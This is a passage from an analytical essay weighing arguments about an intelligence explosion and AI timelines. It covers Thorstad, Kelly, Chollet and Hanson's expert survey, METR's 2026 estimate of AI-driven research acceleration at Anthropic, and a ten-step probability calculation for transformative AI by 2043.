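If nine-tenths of a job goes ten times faster, the whole job goes about 5.3 times faster, and even if that nine-tenths took no time at all, the whole job would go only ten times faster. In AI research the slow part might be building power stations and chip factories, or waiting for experiments to run. This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion over a weekend, but a weaker one against a slower takeoff, because research going five times faster would still be an enormous change, and people reorganise their work to depend less on the slow parts.

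Physical limits give him another reason. The smallest parts of the best transistors were only about ten atoms across when he wrote, so chipmakers can't go on shrinking them for long. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows human intelligence at that power, and nobody has shown that it rules out much greater intelligence in a building with its own power station. Growth in computing also doesn't depend only on better chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of training methods by 3. Together, these give a roughly tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better methods. The growth in spending looks least sustainable, since another decade at that rate would multiply spending by about 9,500.

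### Whether a straight line is slow

Thorstad argues that more hardware doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly.

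The trouble is that whether a line is straight depends on the scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, in which a player rated $\Delta$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

Ignoring draws, a 400-point lead gives a player 10 to 1 odds of winning, an 800-point lead 100 to 1, and a 1,200-point lead 1,000 to 1. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in points but exponentially in its odds of beating its former self, and neither is the true measure of its intelligence.

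The same ambiguity affects claims that AI is exploding. METR's time horizons double every few months, but a chart of their logarithms would show a fairly straight line. Thorstad is right to ask people who predict exponential growth in intelligence what they are measuring, but his own evidence has the same problem. Steady gains in Elo were also enough to take chess programs from losing to every grandmaster to beating all of them.

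### What Chalmers and Bostrom assumed

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap in Good's argument. He proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, successive improvements wouldn't shrink. His evidence was that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

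Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that the pattern would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right.

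Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a more explicit model:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance falls as the AI improves. He defended this by imagining a system whose capacity doubles every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which he thought was about the rate that Moore's law and better software had produced.

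Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. These points seriously weaken the argument for hyperbolic growth. They do less damage to the milder model, in which constant resistance leads to exponential growth, and that would be enough to produce a superintelligence if it continued for a while.

### One loop with four outcomes

Much of this dispute comes down to how fast research gets harder compared with how fast the researchers get better. Suppose that an AI does all the research on improving itself, and that doubling its ability doubles its research speed. Let $d$ be the amount of research that each doubling takes, relative to the doubling before. Each doubling then takes $d/2$ times as long as the last one. If the first takes a year, $n$ doublings take

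$$1 + \frac{d}{2} + \left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

years. For a few values of $d$, that gives:

| Research for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 3 doublings (8 times the ability) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 3 years | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 4.8 years | 113 years |
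| 4 times as much | 7 years | 1,023 years |

Research gets harder in every row, so the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself determine whether the loop speeds up or fades. The loop speeds up when $d$ is below 2, because the AI then improves faster than the problem gets harder, and it fades when $d$ is above 2. At $d = 1.5$ the model produces infinitely many doublings within four years, so some limit missing from the model would have stopped the loop by then.

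The two right-hand columns also differ greatly. Diminishing returns can stretch a thousandfold gain from four years to a thousand, but they make much less difference to an eightfold gain. Thorstad largely concedes this, writing that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Superintelligence as Bostrom defines it might require no more progress than that. But nobody knows what "eight times the ability" would mean in practice, and if the first doubling took twenty years instead of one, every figure in the table would be twenty times bigger.

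Moore's law gives a rough idea of $d$ for hardware. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed to keep up the pace grew eighteenfold. So each doubling took about 1.144 times as much research as the one before, since $1.144^{21.5}$ is close to 18. Because 1.144 is far below 2, the loop would accelerate even in Thorstad's prime example of ideas getting harder to find, if a chip with twice as many transistors made its designers twice as fast.

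Thorstad's argument works here only with his point about hardware and intelligence. Suppose that doubling research speed takes several doublings of hardware. If it takes five, $d$ is about $1.144^5$, or 1.96, and if it takes six, $d$ is about 2.24. So on these figures $d$ exceeds 2 and the loop fades if doubling research speed takes more than about a 36-fold increase in hardware, which could easily be true. Thorstad lists his reasons separately, but neither of these two would stop the loop on its own.

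### Kelly's many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 post on his blog The Technium, that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better at arithmetic than people are. Kelly expects AI to bring many kinds of new minds that think differently from people but aren't superior to them.

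Kelly is right that there are many kinds of intelligence, but Bostrom's definition doesn't need a single scale. If one system does better than another on nearly every dimension, it is ahead no matter how much weight we give each one. A parrot and a dolphin are hard to rank because each is better at some things. The question is whether anyone could build a system that beats the best people at almost everything, and Kelly has a separate argument that nobody can.

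This argument is that engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none of them very well. Machines can outrun, outlift and outcut any human, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. That is a fair observation, but trade-offs apply to a fixed budget, and somebody with ten times the money can buy both a better knife and a better saw. The language models of 2026 are better than GPT-2 at practically everything because their developers had vastly more computing power. A general system can also call on specialised ones, as a language model does when it runs a calculator, and Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could be a network of computers.

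Kelly also asks how anyone knows that humans aren't already at the maximum. Nothing else in physics is infinite, he says, so intelligence probably isn't either. But even if intelligence has a limit, it would be an odd coincidence if that limit lay just above the cleverest people so far, since the birth canal constrained the size of their brains. In chess and Go, where machines and people are easy to compare, the limit turned out to be well above the human champions.

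Kevin Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Thought alone cannot reveal how cells age, because that requires experiments, and experiments on living things take time. A superintelligence studying ageing in mice would still have to wait for the mice to grow old. This is a strong reason to doubt that it would cure ageing in a week. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence can be built, because most experiments in AI research run on computers, where more chips produce more results.

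### Chollet's essay and his later views

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* the same year. Like Kelly, he denied that intelligence is general. He thought a mind is always specialised for a particular body and environment, and cited the same result as Guerzhoy, that no learning method is best across all conceivable data. He also held that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and other people. No individual has ever designed a mind better than their own, so he saw no reason why a single AI would.

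Chollet's other main argument was that the world already contains self-improving systems, and they don't improve explosively. Science is one example, since it produces instruments and methods that make scientists more productive. The number of scientists grew enormously in the twentieth century, but physicists arguably made no more progress from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950.

That December, Yudkowsky replied that a learning method only has to suit the real world, which is orderly. Human brains evolved on the savannah, where nobody designed rockets, and people still went to the moon. He also argued that how much an individual gains from civilisation depends on its brain. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by books and tools, and none of them learned physics.

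Science is a better example for Chollet. Yudkowsky has long argued that science lacks the crucial part of the self-improvement loop, because scientists have better telescopes than Galileo but much the same brains. In an intelligence explosion, the researchers themselves would improve. That difference is real, but progress has stayed steady even as the number of scientists has grown, which is still decent evidence that discoveries get harder. An AI would have to improve fast enough to overcome that difficulty too.

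Chollet has since become much more optimistic about reaching human-level AI. In 2025 he helped launch Ndea, a company that aims to build it, and told Dwarkesh Patel that he now expected it in about five years rather than about ten. This is consistent with his essay, which was about what happens after such a machine exists. But although he is one of the best-known critics of the intelligence explosion, his views don't support the claim that AGI is centuries away.

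### What METR found at Anthropic

All of this was speculation in 2017. As of 2026, AI does a good deal of the work in AI research, and outsiders have started to measure the effect.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the acceleration of AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees, went through internal data and took no payment. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's contribution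 Anthropic's progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR stresses how uncertain this is. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from well-specified tasks, where one would expect AI to look best. This is a concern because Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's agents improve more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders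 therefore cannot check this finding, although it is the one on which Thorstad would most like to see the data.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by a lot more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She is at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. A simplified version of her calculation runs as follows:

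1. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods. If each normally contributes 1 unit a year, the total is 2.
2. To double the total to 4 without faster growth in computing power, better methods have to contribute 3.
3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times C}$.
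4. With $C$ unchanged, tripling the output requires nine times as much work.

Cotra estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares a tenfold speed-up to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, rather than to having ten colleagues, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

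Staff impressions are weak evidence, given how badly programmers misjudged their own speed in the 2025 trial. Kwa (2026) gives a more cautious estimate, based on Anthropic's engineers merging eight times as much code as before. He calculates that if the code is as good as it used to be, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

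Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also supports Thorstad. If researchers who work ten times faster make progress only twice as fast, then the obstacles he predicted, experiments that take time to run and ideas that are harder to find, already offset most of the gain. They have slowed the feedback but haven't stopped it.

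One year of data also can't show whether the loop is speeding up or fading. A company that doubles its pace once has had a useful boost, but an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. METR would need to find another increase next year to see that. Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

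### Why Google reported no speed-up

A few weeks before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI now helps DeepMind's researchers design models, generate training data and find bugs, with humans still in charge.

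Some of the disagreement may be real, since the companies have different models and may use them differently. They may also have measured different things, since METR counted models that Anthropic hadn't released. The two findings needn't conflict, because a speed-up of 1.1 times, the bottom of METR's range, would be very hard to tell from a steady trend.

Kavukcuoglu's remark conflicts less with his company's report than it seems to. If ideas get harder to find every year, a lab needs more and more research just to keep improving its models at the same rate. AI could be supplying much of that extra research, and so be a major factor in the gains, without accelerating them, if research is getting harder about as fast as the researchers improve.

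### Speed and scale, or direction

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks sceptics should stop disputing where AI is going. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) is sceptical of the view that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then transform the world. One of his reasons is that crazy things rarely happen, which is also Thorstad's first reason. But he says the best objections show at most that supporters of this view are wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than they expect, and superintelligence more uneven and less powerful. None of the objections gives a reason to think that AI will stop improving, and Williams doesn't consider any of them decisive.

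This fits the arguments above well. Thorstad's reasons concern how fast growth would be and how long it would last. Kelly's trade-offs suggest that machines' abilities would be uneven, and his thinkism argument implies limits on what a superintelligence could do quickly. The exception is Kelly's suggestion that human intelligence may already be at the maximum, which is his weakest argument.

These critics also neglect how many AI systems could run at once, even if AI reached human level and never got any smarter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even if spending on hardware stops growing. At that rate, a project that needs a billion dollars' worth of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and less than a thousand in ten. People could then run huge numbers of human-level systems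 day and night. Whether a million tireless experts count as a superintelligence depends on the definition (Bostrom's excludes companies), but the distinction might not matter much for most practical purposes.

Williams's distinction supports believers less than it seems to, because people who say "centuries" are disputing the speed of progress. In the loop above, raising $d$ from 2 to 4 turned ten years into a thousand without changing the direction of progress. But Thorstad doesn't estimate $d$ or give a date for superintelligence. To argue from diminishing returns that superintelligence is centuries away, a sceptic needs a measured rate of progress and a rough idea of how much progress remains.

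## Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries

The economist Robin Hanson has tried to supply both numbers. He worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and then NASA from 1985 to 1993, and he presented a paper at an AI conference in 2012. The demo that impressed him most was a program that processed simple videos and wrote a sentence about each. Human judges found that 27% of its sentences were true and 8% described something worth mentioning. *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012) calls this "pretty impressive" for such a hard problem.

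Hanson then guessed that his own area of AI had come 5–10% of the way to human level in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field as long roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put similar questions to fourteen more researchers, mostly people he met at conferences and workshops. He had already concluded in 2012 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and "maybe a great many centuries", at current rates of progress. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* gave an estimate of two to four centuries.

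### From a percentage to a date

Hanson's method is naive extrapolation, which assumes that progress continues at its past average rate. If a field has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance in $y$ years, the whole journey takes $y/f$ years, and the time left is

$$\frac{y}{f} - y.$$

A field that covered 5% in 20 years needs $20/0.05 = 400$ years in all, so 380 remain. At 10% it needs 200 years, and 180 remain. These two answers are where "two to four centuries" comes from, but the full range was much wider:

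| Researcher and year of answer | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left, by naive extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | steady | 380 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | slower | 380 |
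| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | steady | 180 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | faster | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | not given | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | not given | none |

Constraint satisfaction covers puzzles like 3-SAT, in which a program must satisfy many rules at once. Faltings said computers had overtaken people at constraint satisfaction twenty years earlier, and Kautz agreed. Cardie and Kautz were both talking about language, but their answers put human-level performance a century apart, because small differences in a guessed percentage make huge differences to the date.

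The assumption of a steady pace matters even more. Suppose the pace doubles every ten years, and a field has again covered 5% in the last twenty. The second decade must have contributed twice as much as the first, so the two contributed 1.7% and 3.3%. The doubling then continues:

| Decade | Progress in that decade | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 (ends today) | 3.3% | 5% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 11.7% |
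| 4 | 13.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 51.7% |
| 6 | 53.3% | 105% |

The total passes 100% just before the end of the sixth decade, so only about 39 years remain instead of 380.

Several of Hanson's experts reported no change in pace, and he could argue that they would have noticed if it had doubled every ten years. But they could easily have missed a pace that doubled every forty years, because the second decade would then have brought only 19% more progress than the first. At that rate, a field that has covered 5% of the distance to human-level performance would cover the rest in about 109 years. A pace that halved every forty years would be about as hard to notice, and the field would never cover more than 17% of the distance. So "5%, with no noticeable acceleration" is compatible with reaching human-level performance in about a century, in four centuries or never.

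### Thirty-six years or 372

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, applied Hanson's method to two sets of answers in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020). For Hanson's data, the median estimate was 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI (HLAI). Mitchell's answer of 5% produces exactly that figure, because eight of her 380 years had passed by 2020.

The other answers came from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents said which area they had worked in longest, how many years they had worked in it, and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. The median estimate from their answers was 36 years, about a tenth of Hanson's.

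Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested that AI Impacts look at its own veterans separately. The differences were large:

| Time in the field (2016 survey) | Number of people | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

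So experience explains part of the gap, although eight people are a tiny sample and 142 years is still well short of 372.

AI Impacts suggests two possible reasons why veterans' answers imply longer waits. Most of the progress may be recent, so that a long career includes many slow years that lower the average, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. If the pace doubled every ten years, its current level would be about twice the average over a career of twenty or thirty years. The gap between newcomers and veterans is sixfold, so acceleration alone could explain it only if the pace doubled every two years or so. Newcomers may therefore be too easily impressed, as Hanson suspects, though the two groups may also have worked on different problems.

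AI Impacts left out answers of 100% or more because it wanted to know how long the unfinished fields would take. That removed four of the 111 answers to the 2016 survey. The exclusion has little effect here, though it could make the wait look longer. In Hanson's data, dropping the two answers about constraint satisfaction moves the median by about two years, because so many people said 5%.

People who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years to reach human level, while those who answered for a narrower subfield implied 44. This is odd because, if machine learning as a whole includes its subfields, it can't reach human level before they do. The respondents' percentages were probably general impressions rather than measurements.

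In the 2016 survey, 67% said progress in their area was accelerating. Hanson's respondents were more divided. Four said it was getting faster, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing down. The other six didn't answer or may not have been asked. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one report of acceleration, but the table below it lists all four. Three of those four, answering in 2015 and 2016, said the acceleration had begun only in the previous two to five years, roughly when deep learning took off.

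Turning these answers into a date for human-level AI requires another assumption. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson thinks most subfields probably have to reach that level, which would take longer. But a few important subfields might be enough, or the crucial subfield might not exist yet.

### Why Hanson trusts the veterans

Hanson defended his method in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts. He takes what forecasters call an outside view, judging a project by the record of similar work instead of by a theory about what will happen next. He thinks people are bad at judging AI in general because they think about it abstractly and forget the messy details, while somebody who has spent twenty years on one problem remembers everything that didn't work. He therefore puts less weight on surveys that ask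 researchers directly for a date, which usually give much shorter estimates.

He also asked people to judge their fields as researchers had defined them twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could redefine a field around whatever had succeeded and overstate its progress. This precaution is sensible, but it also ties the estimate to problems that researchers once expected to have to solve, and developers may have avoided some of them. Shanahan's field, knowledge representation, studies how to store facts in a form that a program can reason with. Developers of language models mostly skipped this step and trained their models on ordinary text, so slow progress in Shanahan's field did little to slow them.

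Hanson expected the opposite. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticised Yudkowsky for implying a better forecasting record than he could show. Commenters discussed whether Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about self-improving AI, had done any better. Zack M. Davis recalled Hanson's prediction that AIs able to use CYC, the hand-built store of facts from the first section, "should be feasible well before" AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Davis fairly warned that picking out old statements in hindsight is too subjective to count as a forecasting record, but this prediction was specific, and it failed because language models learned from ordinary writing instead.

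Another of Hanson's reasons is that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that it seldom comes in a few big jumps. He points to the best locomotives since about 1800, which improved fairly smoothly, and to academic citations, most of which go to papers of modest influence. Lumpiness greatly affects the chance of an early arrival. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, there is a 14% chance that it comes within thirty years. If it needs a hundred separate advances, one after another, each taking two years on average, it will very probably take between 160 and 240 years, and the chance that it comes within thirty is practically zero.

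This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a two-century average still leaves plenty of room for AGI next year, but it doesn't show that the average is two centuries, because progress can be both smooth and fast. METR's time horizons double every few months, and their growth hasn't depended on one enormous jump.

Hanson's final reason is that the current excitement about AI resembles earlier booms. He counts booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, when people also pointed to amazing demos and thought that machines would soon match humans. In 2019 he considered AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, to be within the normal range of progress in computing. He conceded that past experience would stop being relevant if the "regime" changed, meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives in the field.

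The main question about Hanson's method is now whether the pace of progress has changed. Evidence of acceleration had accumulated by the time of Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later. If someone so experienced can change his mind that quickly, twenty years in the field may be a poor guide to the next ten. What agents have done since makes it hard to believe, as Hanson might argue, that Karpathy was right the first time.

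### The computing power that 372 years would bring

Hanson extrapolated "at current rates of progress", but progress in the two decades before his survey depended partly on better computers. The computing power available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold in those twenty years. If the next 372 years are to resemble them, computing power has to keep growing at the same rate for 18.6 more periods of twenty years:

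$$1000^{18.6} \approx 10^{56}$$

Training GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, took around $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Multiplying that by $10^{56}$ gives a training run of $10^{79}$ operations in 2392. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would power only about $10^{55}$ of the simplest possible operations, even in a room-temperature computer that wasted no energy. So the trend behind the estimate can't last anywhere near 372 years.

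An optimist would conclude that the percentages don't increase steadily. If each percentage point depends on multiplying computing power, the last 90% of the distance may take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%. Biology suggests something similar. More than 99% of evolutionary time passed before chimpanzees appeared, but hardly anyone would call an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities 99% of the way to human level. Human intelligence then followed quickly, in a brain only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's.

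A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion, that human-level AI will arrive even later than 2392 because progress will slow down when computing power stops growing so fast. This would be persuasive if human-level AI needed anywhere near $10^{79}$ operations. But evolution produced human brains on a planet that never had the energy for that many operations, so a requirement that large isn't plausible.

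The sceptic's better reply is that ideas are the bottleneck, and that nobody would know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computing power. Calculations about hardware can't refute that. But Hanson can't easily make this reply, because he has suggested that researchers find better algorithms largely because better hardware lets them try more ideas.

Optimistic extrapolations have a milder version of the same problem. Much of the recent progress came from spending that grew far faster than the economy, and spending can't keep growing that fast for another 36 years either.

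### Checking the fields one by one

People can now check some predictions from Hanson's survey. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, reviewed the earliest answers in a comment under Jotto999's post. He thought that relying entirely on such a survey was crazy, and that its predictions had been terrible in nearly every field.

The estimate fails most clearly on language. Cardie's 20% in twenty years is one percentage point a year, which would add 13 points by 2026 and put the field about a third of the way to human level. Christiano wrote that it was already becoming difficult to think of a language task at which models were worse than people. Since then, models working from written instructions have taken over much of the programming at AI companies and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They still make up facts, some far more than others. Even so,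 it would be very odd to say that they have come only a third of the way from the language programs of 1993 to human level.

Mitchell's estimate for analogy was a quarter of a point a year, or 3.5 points by 2026. She had helped create Copycat, a program that solved puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" Christiano gave one of OpenAI's models ten such puzzles, and it got nine right. In the one it missed, *a* changed to *ab*, and the model had to say what *z* changes to. It answered *zb*, but Christiano presumed the intended answer was *zy*.

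Ten puzzles aren't many, and in 2024 Mitchell and Martha Lewis tried puzzles that used a reordered alphabet. People did well, but the models of the time did much worse, which suggested that the models had partly learned the usual alphabet instead of the general idea. Other researchers replied that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles if it was allowed to write and run code, as today's agents routinely do. People can still dispute whether models reason by analogy as flexibly as humans, but 3.5 points looks far too low.

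Robotics comes closest to justifying Hanson's pessimism. Dollar's answer implies a gain of at most 0.6 of a point by 2026. Christiano admitted that progress in grasping was hard to measure, but thought the field had covered at least another 10% of the distance to human level in about ten years, and that robots in simulation might already be roughly as good as people. Real objects are harder to handle. Meta's V-JEPA 2 robot can move unfamiliar ones, but the video that such systems learn from is still scarce. Almost any visible improvement would exceed 0.6 of a point, so Dollar's rate was probably too slow, but the field could still be a long way from human level.

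Meese's answer about vision may not belong in the survey. He studies how humans see, so his 5% could refer to how well scientists understand human vision rather than how well machines can see. Christiano noticed this problem, and he also skipped knowledge representation because he didn't know what the 10% meant.

His check is also limited. He tested a model on only one of the fields and gave his impressions of the others, he had the benefit of hindsight, and he was already optimistic about current methods. But nearly all the errors he found were in the same direction, and progress since then, especially in language, has made them larger.

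That seriously weakens the idea that AI advances a steady 5% every twenty years, but it doesn't show that AGI is close. Computers passed human level in constraint satisfaction more than thirty years ago without becoming generally intelligent. The subfields in Hanson's survey also didn't include some of the abilities that sceptics now say AI lacks, such as continual learning, so AI could reach human level in all of those subfields and still lack something essential.

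### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson has since given an earlier date than "two to four centuries" suggests. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he put his median for human-level AI at roughly 2150, which is 124 years from now. He said he was very uncertain about the date but "pretty sure" it wouldn't be within thirty years, and that he would be happy to bet on that.

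Hanson's reason was economic. Far more income went to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and he thought people should worry about AI displacing them once that share got high.

AI's share of income is a useful check on hype, because customers don't pay for demos that never become useful products. But it can badly understate how much work machines do. Offices once paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic, and computers now do vastly more of it for almost nothing. If competition makes AI cheap, its share of income could stay small while it takes over a great deal of work. It would also give late warning of advances, since companies take time to adopt new systems.

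Hanson's longer estimate in *The Age of Em*, two to four centuries, was for how long ordinary AI research would take, not for every route to superintelligence. He expected brain emulations to arrive first, though he later guessed that they were only a bit more likely than language models to be the first human-level machines. He also doesn't expect a long pause after human-level machines arrive. He thinks the world economy could double every few months once factories run by cheap human-level AIs can build more factories and more AIs.

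More recently he has found a different reason to think that AI could be very late. His blog post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* starts from the assumption that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. Birth rates are falling, so he expects the population to peak in about thirty years and then shrink, taking the economy and most innovation with it. If the economy has been doubling every $D$ years and then halves every $H$ years, all the innovation during the endless decline adds up to only as much as continued growth would have produced in

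$$D \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{H}{D}\right)$$

years. With $D = 23.9$ and $H = 60$, that comes to about 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, which would have taken the world to about 2097. After that, innovation would stay low until some time after birth rates recovered, plausibly many centuries later. Hanson thinks that reaching human-level AI before the pause will be "quite a challenge".

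This argument for "centuries" is more interesting than the survey's because it gives a reason why progress might stop. Hanson's median of 2150 falls after the 2097 deadline, so if AI needs that much innovation, it could miss that deadline and arrive far later than 2150. But the argument assumes that innovation depends on the number of people until AI reaches human level. If METR is right that AI has already nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, machines can add to the research workforce well before they can do everything a person can, and a shrinking population matters less.

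## A ten-step calculation that puts transformative AI by 2043 below one percent

Hanson based his estimate of two to four centuries on how much progress AI had already made. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders instead multiplied the probabilities of ten things that still had to go right, and got about 0.4%. They published the calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), their entry in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy.

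By transformative AGI they meant roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they set the limit at $25 an hour. This includes manual work, so the AI needs robots. The definition excludes a cheap AGI that is excellent at some jobs but very bad at others. It also excludes a superhuman AGI that is too expensive, such as a machine that out-thinks every living scientist for $1,000 an hour, even though that would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

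These are the ten steps. The last two columns, which aren't in the paper, show the probabilities for someone with a quarter or a half less doubt about every step. For example, halving the doubt turns a 60% chance of success into 80%.

| Step, by 2043 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | A quarter less doubt | Half the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| People find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 55% | 70% |
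| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 37% | 58% |
| People invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 59.5% | 73% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
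| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **2.9%** | **12%** |

A reader who is a little more hopeful about each step gets an answer seven times as high, and one who has half the doubt about each step gets an answer thirty times as high. None of the figures in the last column seems extreme, but the product is very sensitive because the changes multiply together.

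### How little depends on the missing theory

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that people would probably invent the necessary algorithms by 2043. Raising that step to 100% would increase their estimate only from 0.4% to 0.67%. Also raising the learning step, which requires another invention, to 100% would bring the estimate to just 1.7%. The cost step alone divides the total by more than six, and the five kinds of derailment together divide it by about 2.7.

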